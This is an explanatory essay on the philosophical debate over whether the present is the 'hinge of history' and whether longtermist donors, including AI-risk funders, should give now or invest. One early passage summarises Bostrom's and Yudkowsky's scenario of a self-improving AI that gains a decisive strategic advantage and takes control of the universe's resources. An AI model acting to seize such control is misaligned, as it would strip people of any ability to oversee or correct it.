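# The hinge-of-history debate and the timing of spending on AI risk

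## Giving now or later before 2019

The hinge-of-history claim is that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Philosophers dispute it. The claim matters to donors because those who accept it have a reason to spend money soon, while those who reject it may do more good by investing the money and spending it later. It matters most to longtermists, who hold that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in choosing what to do. Deciding when to spend is especially hard for funders of work on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), who do not know how many years they have.

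### Parfit's remark

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who made the claim behind it in three versions over some thirty years. Parfit (1984) made it briefly in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a part of *Reasons and Persons*, before turning to a puzzle about personal identity. He called the ethics of future generations the most important part of moral theory because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". Parfit (2011), in *On What Matters*, gave the claim its name: "We live during the hinge of history." He wrote that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would come through its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

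Parfit gave the boldest version in June 2015 at the Oxford Union, where he spoke at the invitation of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), quotes him as saying that "we are living now at the most critical part of human history", and perhaps of the history of the universe. Parfit reasoned that intelligent life may exist nowhere else in the observable universe. If so, only humans could found a galaxy-spanning civilisation that lasts for billions of years, and "we could blow it, we could end it".

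MacAskill notes that Parfit asserted the claim in his books without arguing for it. The talk contains one argument for it that concerns timing. A large asteroid or some other disaster could end a species confined to one planet, so the danger should fall once people have settled elsewhere. Being alone in the universe raises the stakes of extinction in any century, so it gives no reason to single out this one. *Derek Parfit*, an online profile, recounts his best-known thought about extinction, which is that a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills almost everyone, because it also prevents all the generations that would have followed. This can help a donor decide what to protect, but not when to spend the money.

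### Two pictures of a decisive period

One of two pictures of history that could support Parfit's claim is the time of perils, a period of unusually high extinction risk that ends if humanity survives it. The astronomer Carl Sagan coined the term. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined many planets on which a species discovers science, acquires the power to destroy itself, and then either restrains that power or perishes. He observed that on Earth, the ability to wipe out the species and the ability to leave the planet arrived within the same few centuries of a 4.5-billion-year history. A person placed at a random time in the planet's past or future would have less than one chance in ten million of landing in those centuries. Sagan wrote that "our leverage on the future is high just now."

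MacAskill points out that high risk alone does not make a period influential. The risk also has to fall afterwards. If humanity faced a one-in-five chance of extinction in every century, it could expect to last only about five centuries, and surviving the present one would secure very little. People must also be able to reduce the risk, or donors would have nothing useful to fund. Parfit seems to have believed that both conditions held. In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), he wrote that if people reduce the risks and humanity survives the next few centuries, its successors could end those risks by spreading through the galaxy.

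The other picture is value lock-in, an event after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates it above all with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected the event to be the invention of AI more intelligent than people. On their view, someone builds an AI that can improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Within perhaps days or weeks, it exceeds the intelligence of all humanity combined. Its goals then determine what happens to every resource in the reachable universe, unless its makers have managed to give it human values, in which case human preferences do. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first such system "might well get a decisive strategic advantage". He gave human-level machine intelligence a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century,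 but allowed that it might come considerably sooner or much later.

The time-of-perils and lock-in views overlap, because a superintelligent AI could also cause extinction, but they differ in what they imply about when to give. In a time of perils, a fatal disaster could strike in any year, so each year a donor waits carries some risk of being too late. Lock-in is more like a single deadline on an unknown date. Saving may be sensible until shortly before it, but any money left unspent afterwards is useless.

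### Comparing two dates

Patient philanthropy is the policy of investing now in order to give more later, possibly after decades or centuries. The case for it starts from compound interest. MacAskill supposes a real (after-inflation) return of 5% a year, at which a fund would grow about 17,000-fold over 200 years. If the return exceeds the growth rate of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of that economy also grows sevenfold over the same period. A delay of 200 years hardly matters to a longtermist if civilisation may last for billions of years.

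Parfit also rejected the social discount rate, which economists often use to give a harm less weight the further off it lies. He called the practice indefensible and pointed out that, at 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. A donor who agrees with him gives full weight to a life saved two centuries from now, while the money that might save it compounds. Taken by itself, this view adds to the case for saving, though Parfit also thought the coming centuries were the most important in history.

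What could outweigh the growth of the fund is an unusually good opportunity to spend it today. The useful quantity here is influentialness: the expected good that a unit of resources does at a given time if someone spends it directly instead of investing it. MacAskill later refined the idea, but the simple version is enough for a comparison between spending now and spending T years from now. Let r be the yearly real return and h the yearly chance of losing the money, whether through fraud, confiscation or value drift, the tendency of a donor or institution to abandon its original aims over time. Waiting wins if

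(1 + r)^T × (1 − h)^T × (later influentialness ÷ present influentialness) > 1

The first factor is how much the money grows, and the second is the probability that it remains available for its intended use. With an annual return of 5%, an annual loss rate of 0.5% and a wait of 20 years, the money grows by a factor of 2.65 and has a probability of about 0.905 of remaining available. The product is 2.40, and 1 ÷ 2.40 is about 0.42, so waiting is better if the later date is more than about 42% as influential as the present.

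The loss rate in this example is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A loss rate of 5% a year slightly more than cancels the return, so the later date would have to be about 5% more influential than today to justify waiting. At the original rate of 0.5% and with a wait of 200 years, the later date would need to be only about one six-thousandth as influential.

Parfit's wording also matters. If the next few centuries are all equally decisive, the ratio stays at 1 throughout, and a donor with a safe fund should wait for most of that time. Only his 2015 version, in which the critical time is *now*, conflicts with saving, and only if opportunities decline faster than the fund grows.

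The test leaves out diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar does less good as more is spent on the same purpose at the same time. This hardly matters for a small donor. But when a foundation pays for much of a field, spending 2.4 times as much on one date will do less than 2.4 times as much good, which is a reason to spread the spending over both dates. The test also leaves out benefits that grow over time. A vaccinated child may earn more as an adult, and a trained researcher may train others.

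### Early answers, 2013 to 2015

Growth of that kind was at issue in April 2013, when the economist Robin Hanson spoke in Berkeley alongside Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013), Hanson recommended several ways to make donations more effective, including investing the money and giving it later. He concluded from how few people use these methods that donors mostly want to look good. Hassenfeld and his colleague Holden Karnofsky objected that helping people who are sick or under-schooled creates benefits that grow faster than the economy.

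Hanson replied in a blog post, *If More Now, Less Later*, which argued from recipients' own behaviour. People who save a dollar give up what it would have bought today, including medicine or training that would have helped them in later years. They must therefore expect the savings to help them more in the future than those purchases would have. So unless recipients save nothing and borrow as much as they can, a donor who invests on their behalf and pays out later will help their future selves more than a gift today would. Hanson had previously held that waiting makes sense only if the return exceeds the rate of economic growth. He now thought any positive return was enough, provided that need will be as great later. He also thought donors could wait until the end of their own lives rather than for centuries, which would avoid having to trust others to spend the money as they wished.

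Hanson's condition on recipients is demanding, since very poor people may well be unable to save or to borrow any more. He granted that this could favour helping them at once, but answered that other people will be in the same position later. His argument also covers only help that the recipients could have bought for themselves. Nobody in the 23rd century can buy protection against an extinction in the 21st, so compound interest is the only part of his case that applies to work against extinction. He pressed that point hard elsewhere. A forum post, *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, quotes his calculation that a 2% return over 12,000 years multiplies a gift by a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros), even after allowing for only one chance in a thousand that anyone receives it. Hanson used the figure to ask whether people who will not invest on those terms care about the distant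 future at all. He also listed living in "an unusual time of great need or danger" among the good reasons to give now, which is close to the hinge claim.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered the timing of work rather than money in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord gave one reason for working late, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may find out afterwards that the main danger was elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord also gave several reasons for working early. It is better to correct a wrong course before going far along it. Skills and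 well-run organisations bring benefits for longer if people build them sooner. Some research has to proceed in stages and cannot be hurried at the end.

Ord's remaining reason was growth. Money invested at a few per cent might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. He thought an early hour spent recruiting people to the cause could well yield a hundred hours of work later, at least until the easiest recruits had joined. AI experts in one survey had given even odds of roughly human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. Given that timeline, he judged that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as later work. Based on these order-of-magnitude guesses, he recommended that people spend the next decade choosing a direction, building up skills and recruiting,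 and leave most research on particular risks for afterwards. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or earns the subject academic respect.

Whether recruiting and training people counts as giving now or giving later depends on the definition. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of like-minded altruists as investment. By this definition, a foundation that pays to train researchers is investing, even though the money appears as spending in its accounts.

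Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at the institute, accepted most of this but argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that it overlooked how uncertainty about when AI will arrive favours early research. If AI comes late, many people will have had decades to make it safe. If it comes soon, for example in 2030, money saved for 2050 will be no use and only people already working on safety can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort.

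He put this into a simple model. "Soon" meant the next 20 years and "later" the 50 years after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, he took the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work is then worth an amount proportional to one divided by that total, so a year's research added to a hundred years' worth does ten times as much as a year added to a thousand. The value of extra work aimed at early AI, relative to extra work aimed at late AI, comes out as the product of three ratios:

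(chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ to later) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

Researchers at the institute supplied estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. These implied that early AI was between four and five times less likely than late AI, but that work aimed at it was still about three times as valuable at the margin. A second model assumed that work leads to more work, so that a 1% addition to all the work done so far remains a 1% addition permanently. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 gives 0.66, which makes work for late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

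The inputs are unreliable. Only five people estimated the second and third ratios, and their answers for the third ranged from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest figure for every term and about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the result. He concluded only that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that early scenarios probably got too little attention. He suspected that one cause was embarrassment, since anyone who spends twenty years preparing for early AI will most likely look foolish at the end.

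He therefore favored starting two kinds of work at once. In case AI came early, he wanted immediate technical research, for instance on how to give a machine the values its makers intend, even if researchers had to assume a lot about what the machine would be like. In case it came late, he agreed with Ord that present work should mostly aim to attract more people to the problem.

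## MacAskill's case that the present is probably not the hinge

While Ord and Cotton-Barratt compared dates a few decades apart, MacAskill compared the present with the whole of the future and concluded that it is probably not the hinge. He first made the case in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. He observed that longtermists also tended to accept the hinge claim, and thought many of those he knew would give it a probability above 30%. He found this odd, because someone can think that the distant future matters most and also expect a later century to have more power over it.

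He rewrote the post as a working paper in September 2020, and a lightly edited version became a chapter in a 2022 book on Parfit's legacy. All the versions share two main arguments, one from base rates and one from past trends. Among other changes, he compares people in the paper, whereas he had mostly compared centuries in the post. He also concludes that impartial altruists should generally invest, after making no immediate claim in the post about what donors should do.

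MacAskill also dropped a third argument. In the post he had suggested that people who seem to live at the most influential time ever should suspect they live in a computer simulation, since later civilisations would probably want to simulate such periods. Preventing extinction would matter much less inside a simulation. Even in 2019 he was reluctant to rely on this argument, and thought it more likely that some of the arguments for the hinge were weak.

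### What makes a person influential

In the post, MacAskill calls one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at the first, provided they spend it directly. In the paper, he defines influentialness for a person at a particular time instead of for the time alone. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic does not have the same opportunities as the staff of a large foundation in the same year. Influentialness corresponds to one term in Philip Trammell's economic model, which handles diminishing returns separately.

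Influentialness depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of entering politics would have been highly influential, even if they had kept quiet and changed nothing.

Influence also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer might have had the chance to shape the future of humanity without being able to know it. MacAskill would call that moment pivotal, but the hunter-gatherer was not influential, because people can't direct resources at an opportunity they can't see. People today could be in the same position, with great opportunities available but the understanding needed to use them still a century away.

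The probabilities behind "expected good" are those of the person deciding now, even when the money will go to someone with better evidence. MacAskill explains this with the standard method for valuing information. Suppose you have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for some money, and you believe a person in the future would have an 80% chance. If the right use is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, the expected value is 0.6 if you spend the money yourself and 0.8 if you pass it on. You should therefore pass it on if less than a quarter of it would be lost on the way, since 0.75 × 0.8 is 0.6.

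The same reasoning applies if the opportunities may change. Suppose a donor's best option today is worth 1. If a later person has an even chance of finding an option worth 2 or one worth 0.5, the average is 1.25 and waiting is better. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and spending now is better. MacAskill describes future people, "somewhat cold-heartedly", as machines for turning resources into good outcomes. Because the donor judges the outcomes, a clever successor who has abandoned the donor's aims would use the resources poorly by the donor's standards.

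The definition excludes investment because otherwise earlier people would nearly always count as more influential than later ones. They could invest money and leave a larger sum to be spent at an influential time. When MacAskill says that people in 1600 were less influential than people today, he means that they could do less good by spending directly. This is compatible with the view that a fund started in 1600 might have done a great deal of good by now.

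### The base-rates argument

MacAskill tests the claim that people alive now are among the very most influential out of an astronomical number who will ever live, which he suggests reading as being in the top million. This is bolder than Parfit's claim, which was about the next few centuries. MacAskill chose the bolder claim because a donor who learns that the critical time is a hundred years away has a reason to save, just as if it were a thousand years away.

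MacAskill starts with a prior, the probability we should assign to the claim that the present is the hinge of history before considering the evidence for it. He bases it on what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, which says you should start by treating yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If *n* people ever live, your chance of being among the *m* most influential is *m*/*n*. By the same reasoning, someone who knows only that they live in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the country's hundred funniest people.

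The number of future people could be enormous, because Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. If their descendants settle a thousandth of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars and live in the same numbers around each, the total reaches a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill also calculates the chance for a total of a hundred trillion people and gets one in 100 million.

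Strong evidence can overcome a low prior, and a Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence has to be. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false:

Bayes factor = P(evidence | hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence | not hypothesis)

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds after it. A prior of one in 100 million is odds of about 1 to 100 million, and a probability of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9. Getting from the first to the second takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. A footnote in the chapter mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as P(hypothesis | evidence) ÷ P(not hypothesis | evidence), which is the odds after the evidence, but the chapter's calculations use the correct definition.

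He compares this with medical research. A randomised trial that only just reaches the usual standard of significance, a p-value of 0.05, has a Bayes factor of about 3 under reasonable assumptions. It would raise a probability of one in 100 million to three in 100 million. A factor of 100, which statisticians call "decisive", would raise it to one in a million. The case for the time of perils or for value lock-in rests on informal arguments about events that have not happened, rather than on data, and mostly does not extend a measured trend or follow from a well-understood mechanism. Few outside critics had examined it closely. MacAskill saw no reason to give it much more weight than one good trial, let alone some three million times as much.

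MacAskill's figures in the post were milder, but his method was faulty. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which he took as the maximum, and so expected a million centuries to come. He then counted only the first tenth of them, because late centuries have few people left to affect, and arrived at a prior of 1 in 100,000. William Kiely, a commenter, pointed out that the prior for this century must be at least as high as the chance that humanity dies out during it, because if this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential of those remaining. With a 1% risk of extinction in each century and a limit of 1,000 centuries, Kiely's method gave the present century a prior of about 4.65%.

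MacAskill acknowledged a mistake and corrected the post in March 2020. He now applied the prior of 1/*n* only on the assumption that civilisation lasts *n* centuries, and he tested the joint claim that this is the most influential time and that a vast future lies ahead. He argued that longtermists can concentrate on worlds with a vast future because so much more is at stake in them. Kiely replied that a world may have a short future because people had the chance to secure a long one and failed. MacAskill's own definition of influentialness supports this reply, since it counts what people could have done. If humanity destroys itself in 2080, his hinge claim will have been false because the number of people who ever lived will not be astronomical, yet the people who might have prevented the catastrophe will have been extremely influential.

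The prior does most of the work in this argument, and both Ord and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputed it.

### A fishy conclusion

Ordinary evidence often overcomes a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees the cards dealt face up should believe they are in the order they appear to be. The hinge claim's low prior therefore cannot be decisive by itself.

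MacAskill answers that the claim is fishy as well as improbable. A claim is fishy if you would expect to see the same thing under some other, fairly plausible hypothesis. For example, a pack of cards might come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the same in diamonds, and so on. This order is exactly as improbable as any other from a shuffled pack, but it could also mean that nobody shuffled. If one pack in a thousand goes unshuffled and unshuffled packs start in order, that explanation is more probable than a fair shuffle by a factor of about 10^65. A jumbled order has no such rival explanation.

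MacAskill gives reasons to suspect that people who make the hinge claim are reasoning badly. Current events are vivid to them, while those of other ages are dim or unknown. He cites Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to conquer the remaining feudal lords because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin later unified China, so the moment was important, but hardly as important as Li Si claimed. MacAskill adds that people who want more done about extinction, including himself and Parfit, have a motive to overstate the danger. In the post he also listed past scares over new technology, including trains, bicycles and many modern drugs, but admitted that these were only anecdotes.

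*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* also estimates how often such reasoning goes wrong, though MacAskill later left this estimate out. He assumed that people would almost certainly see apparent evidence of a hinge if they were living at one, and would have about a 1% chance of seeing it if they were not. He got the 1% by supposing that only one century in the past 10,000 years would have offered its inhabitants a strong-looking case. He thought this generous to the hinge claim, given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and two world wars. The Bayes factor is then 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. After allowing for the general arguments in favour, he put the probability that the present is the hinge between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". With the chapter's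 prior of one in 100 million, the same factor would give a probability of one in a million.

The 1% estimate depends on treating every reason for thinking one's own age is momentous as the same kind of evidence. A German in 1520 had good reason to believe that the world was changing permanently, but not that anyone would soon be able to kill every human being. The more specific the evidence is, the fewer past centuries could have produced it by mistake, and the higher the Bayes factor might be. MacAskill's warning about bias still applies, because people can also fool themselves about how specific and strong the evidence is.

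### The next thousand years

MacAskill thinks that falling back on the claim that the present is enormously influential, but not the most influential time of all, concedes more than it seems to. In the story he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the arrival of AI more intelligent than people determines everything that follows, so those who live through it must be among the most influential people ever. Anyone who finds that conclusion too implausible to believe must also reject the story. And if a more influential time is still to come, longtermists should try to pass their money on to people living then.

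In another reply, in the comments on the post, Greg Lewis argued that a donor needs to compare the present only with the times the money can reach, not with the distant past or a million years from now. MacAskill accepted the point, and in the paper he added a restricted version of the claim, that people alive now are among the very most influential of those who will live in the next 1,000 years. He found this version much more plausible than the original. But he estimated that anywhere from billions to hundreds of billions of people will live in that period, and he still thought it improbable that those alive today could do the most good with a unit of resources.

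He gave no figures for it, which the forum writer Ben Snodin regretted in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*. As an illustration, if 100 billion people live in the next thousand years, the prior for being in the top million is 1 in 100,000. A Bayes factor of about 11,000, a thousandth of what the original claim needed, would raise it to 1 in 10.

The figure falls further if the money cannot be saved for as long. A donor who doesn't trust anyone to look after a fund for more than fifty years only has to compare the present decade with the next four. By the same method, the present decade starts with a one-in-five chance of being the best time to spend, and fairly ordinary evidence could settle whether it is. The base-rates argument therefore gives little guidance on timing to a funder who expects powerful AI within a few decades, although it may still be a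 reason to doubt that forecast. MacAskill was wary of setting any limit on how long money can be saved, because even a small chance of a fund surviving for more than 1,000 years could be worth a lot if the fund might by then own a significant fraction of the world's wealth.

### The argument from past trends

MacAskill's other main argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that people have become more influential over time, mostly because they have gained knowledge and opportunities. Both should keep growing, so donors could pass their money to later people who will probably be more influential than they are.

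MacAskill starts with a well-educated European in 1600. Such a person had few ways to shape the long-run future, except perhaps through religion. Nobody knew about the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes, or could have done anything about it. Educated people believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They also thought that women and people of other races and religions counted for less than Christian men, and they accepted slavery and torture. Even a generous donor would have chosen very different causes from a modern altruist. He thinks we should clearly want this person to have passed their money on to us.

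MacAskill admits that 1920 and 1970 are harder cases. In the post, he wrote that even a few decades earlier, a longtermist would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Carl Shulman, who advises donors on existential risk, replied that Alan Turing and other founders of computer science had discussed the dangers of intelligent machines, and that people had feared engineered plagues since the early 20th century. MacAskill conceded that his claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". In the paper, he accepts that people could have known of such risks by then, and relies on other gains in knowledge. Scientists worked out nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come into existence, became a serious subject only after Parfit's 1984 book. Until the 2010s, nobody knew how successful deep learning would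 be, so it was hard to tell what useful work on AI safety would look like.

He expects more discoveries of this kind, because large gaps in our knowledge remain. Nobody knows how likely civilisation is to recover from a disaster that leaves some survivors, or how to forecast well more than a few years ahead. Philosophers have no good theory of how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. An answer to any of these questions could change what a longtermist ought to fund.

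He makes a similar comparison for donors who want only to help people of their own time. In his view, earlier donors did not clearly have better opportunities, even though the world was much poorer. In the 1920s nobody had cheap medicines that could save the lives of the very poor. In the 1970s there were some superb opportunities, such as eradicating smallpox, but he doubts that a donor could have picked them out in advance from the many aid projects that failed.

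The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that later generations will have better values by the donor's own standards. MacAskill believes in moral progress, but he also discussed the alternative in the post. A Victorian who simply wanted Victorian values to prevail would have done better to act at once, or to leave the money to a foundation bound to those values, than to trust the judgement of people in the 21st century. The second assumption is that people will keep getting better at shaping the future for long enough. On the lock-in view, too, this ability should grow steadily, until one event settles the future and people's influence collapses. The record since 1600 is consistent with both views, so it is not evidence of how close the collapse is.

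MacAskill does not think donors should wait forever. The growth of knowledge will slow at some point, and may already be slowing. Each generation that passes also leaves a little less of the future to influence, and eventually the harm from waiting will exceed the benefit.

### Two concessions

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in two ways that support the hinge claim. The first is that everyone lives on one planet. If humanity spreads to other stars, nearly all the people who ever live will be scattered across many worlds. On one planet, a single disaster can kill everyone. The population and economy are also small compared with what may come, so a given sum is a larger share of the world's resources. And people can talk to almost anyone alive without delay, whereas a message to even the nearest star would take four years. He says that this should cause a "major update" towards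 the hinge claim, especially the point about size.

MacAskill then qualifies this concession. The yearly chance of a collision with a large asteroid is about one in a hundred million, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across. Many mammal species survived the impact that killed off the dinosaurs. Most people who study existential risk worry more about hostile superintelligence, against which a second planet would offer little protection. Ord put the total existential risk for this century at about one in six, almost two-thirds of it from AI. The single-planet period could also last a long time. If growth slows, humanity might stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and this century would be only one of several hundred with the same advantages.

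The other peculiarity of the present is fast growth, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Following Hanson, he argues that growth this fast must be brief, because even at 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy 10^19 times the size of today's. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, they are most likely to encounter those inventions during a period of rapid invention. MacAskill writes that anyone who gives a 10% chance to the most influential time falling in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least 10% to its falling within the present 10,000-year period.

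This concession may be larger than he suggests. At ten billion people per century, a trillion people live in 10,000 years. A 10% chance that the million most influential people ever are among them gives each of the trillion a chance of one in ten million. On his largest estimate of the future population, each person's chance started at one in a million trillion. A short informal argument about growth has raised that probability by a factor of 100 billion, though he had doubted that informal arguments could justify a factor of 10 million. In reply to Ord, he said he would understand if someone preferred to build such facts about the present into the prior. Either way, the huge population estimates no longer affect the answer, and the dispute is about which part of the next few thousand years matters most.

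MacAskill's argument is stronger on that point. Fast growth and life on a single planet will probably both continue for some time, so they give little reason to pick this century as the hinge over the next two or three. He adds that rapid change makes longtermists less effective in one respect, because they cannot rely on projects with very distant benefits when technology keeps changing the conditions. In a stable world they could fund such projects, which others neglect.

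### From doubt about the hinge to investing

MacAskill sees a strong initial case for investing because a fund growing at 5% a year would be about 17,000 times larger after 200 years. That case could fail if the present were exceptionally influential, but he argues that it probably isn't, so he still favors investing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper also concludes that the case for investment remains "strong".

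Spending now comes out ahead only if a unit of resources does more than 17,000 times as much good today as it would in 200 years, assuming that the fund survives and that returns do not diminish. That can be true even if the present is probably not the hinge, because influentialness is an expected value. If there is a 1% chance that a dollar spent today does ten million times as much good as one spent in 200 years, and otherwise the two do the same, then today's dollar does about 100,000 times as much good on average, and the donor should spend it. MacAskill made a similar point in the post. He thought it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hinge claim were true, whether its probability is 30% or 0.1%.

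The fund also has to survive. In the comments, MacAskill argued that a small donor can expect a return of at least 2% a year, and that the yearly chance of losing the money should be lower than that. He counted value drift as a loss to the extent that the new aims are worse than the old. Donors could protect themselves by writing their values down precisely, choosing their successors carefully and spreading the money over several countries. One commenter doubted that these precautions would be enough. Limited evidence on individual altruists suggested that 11% a year had drifted away in one group and 18% in another. At a loss rate of 11%, a fund earning 5% shrinks in expectation by about 6.5% a year. Institutions may well be steadier than individuals, but the commenter guessed that charities typically keep to their founding values for only about a decade after the founders leave.

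MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investing, as well as buying shares. In the post he suggested that research in social science and in moral and political philosophy might also become more attractive, since it would help later donors choose well. He agreed with a commenter that building a movement is only partly investment, because it hands resources to future people but also changes the course of events directly.

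The advice therefore departs less from what longtermists were already doing than it first appears. Shulman pointed out that most of effective altruists' wealth was already invested, and that much of their giving went to building new fields. MacAskill agreed, but attributed this largely to practical obstacles, such as a shortage of people to manage more spending, rather than to any deliberate plan. He said that his view in 2019, all things considered, favoured a mixture, with a significant proportion of effort going to near-term risks and the rest to the long term. He later changed his mind about how influential the present is.

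## Replies that defend an unusually influential present

In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill said he was surprised that Ord, commenting on his post, rejected his tiny prior. He had expected critics to accept it and claim that the evidence was strong enough to overcome it. Other critics questioned MacAskill's definitions, his view of the evidence, or the step from doubting that the present is the hinge of history to investing.

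### A prior that favours early times

MacAskill's prior gives everyone who will ever live the same chance of being the most influential. Ord instead thinks of the hinge as something that can happen only once. If humanity dies out this century, or permanently secures itself against extinction, no later century can be the most influential. A far-future century can be the hinge only if every earlier century has passed without one, so its chance is lower than the present's, even if each century is equally dangerous for the people who reach it.

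Nobody knows how likely a hinge is in any one century, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for this kind of ignorance. If something has failed to happen *n* times in a row, you pretend that before you began counting you had seen it happen once and fail to happen once. Its chance of happening next time is then 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Ord's comment used a close relative, the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an observation each way instead of a whole one:

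chance that the next century is the hinge = 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

After 100 centuries without a hinge, the next century has about a 0.5% chance of being one. After 2,000 centuries, roughly the age of the human species, the chance is about 0.025%, or one in 4,000. MacAskill gave one in 2,000 in the interview, which is the figure from Laplace's version.

Ord arrives at close to one in 20, as he explained in March 2020 in another episode of the same podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He counts people instead of centuries, and about 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Laplace's rule then gives the present a probability of about 5%, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 2.5%. Counting people instead of centuries changes the answer by a factor of 100, far more than the factor of two between the two rules.

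He also distrusts an even spread because no probability distribution can give every number up to infinity the same chance, so a prior over an unlimited future has to give later dates less probability. If you then learn that humanity cannot outlast a certain date, you should remove the probability beyond it and scale up the rest, which still favours early centuries. Ord also shared Kiely's objection that such a small prior for the hinge would almost rule out extinction this century.

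Even someone who doubts Ord's prior can reach a much higher estimate than MacAskill's. A person who is 90% sure of MacAskill's model and 10% sure of Ord's should put the chance at about one in 200. A Bayes factor of 22 would raise that to one in 10, compared with the 11 million needed under MacAskill's figures. The two claims are not quite the same, since Ord's concerns a period and MacAskill's a million individuals, but a donor deciding when to give needs to know about the period.

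In comments on the post, Carl Shulman proposed a mechanism for Ord's idea. If every century has some chance of an event that permanently settles the future, later centuries are less likely to have anything left to settle. At Wiblin's illustrative chance of one in 1,000 per century, the chance that the future remains unsettled after 10,000 centuries is about one in 22,000. Shulman added that early people have a larger share of the influence because there are fewer of them. Societies are also getting better at passing on their values unchanged, first through writing and perhaps later through AI systems that copy their own goals exactly. Some people now care about the distant future but most do not, so the few who do can influence it with few resources.

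### MacAskill's objections to the early prior

MacAskill objected that Ord's rule depends on when you start counting. If the question is about the most important century in human history, the count begins with the first humans. If it is about the history of life, the count begins about four billion years ago, and the Jeffreys prior for the present century falls to one in 80 million. MacAskill thinks his own rule avoids this problem. For example, the chance of being the most beautiful human is one divided by the number of humans, and the chance for mammals is one divided by the number of mammals. But his rule also requires a decision about whom to count, and Wiblin thought it suspicious to base conclusions about the future of the world on where biologists draw the line between species.

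A more damaging objection is that someone who applied Laplace's rule at the dawn of the species would have expected the hinge to come early, with only about one chance in 2,000 that it would still be ahead after 2,000 centuries. Ord called this the best objection to his approach. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, suggested that he could accept the result, since the human population was once tiny and events then might have decided a great deal. Ord didn't believe the result, because he thought that humanity could still go extinct soon or reach a future close to the best possible one, so nothing in the past can have settled its future. He considered adding a second factor, people's power to affect the future, which would start low and grow. The combined probability would then rise and later fall, but at an unknown date. He worried that he was starting to rig the model by building in things he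 already knew.

MacAskill also thought Ord was answering a different question. Laplace's rule suits an event such as extinction, which either has or has not happened yet. Influentialness is how much good a unit of resources can do. It can rise for centuries as people learn more, and one influential century does not rule out another.

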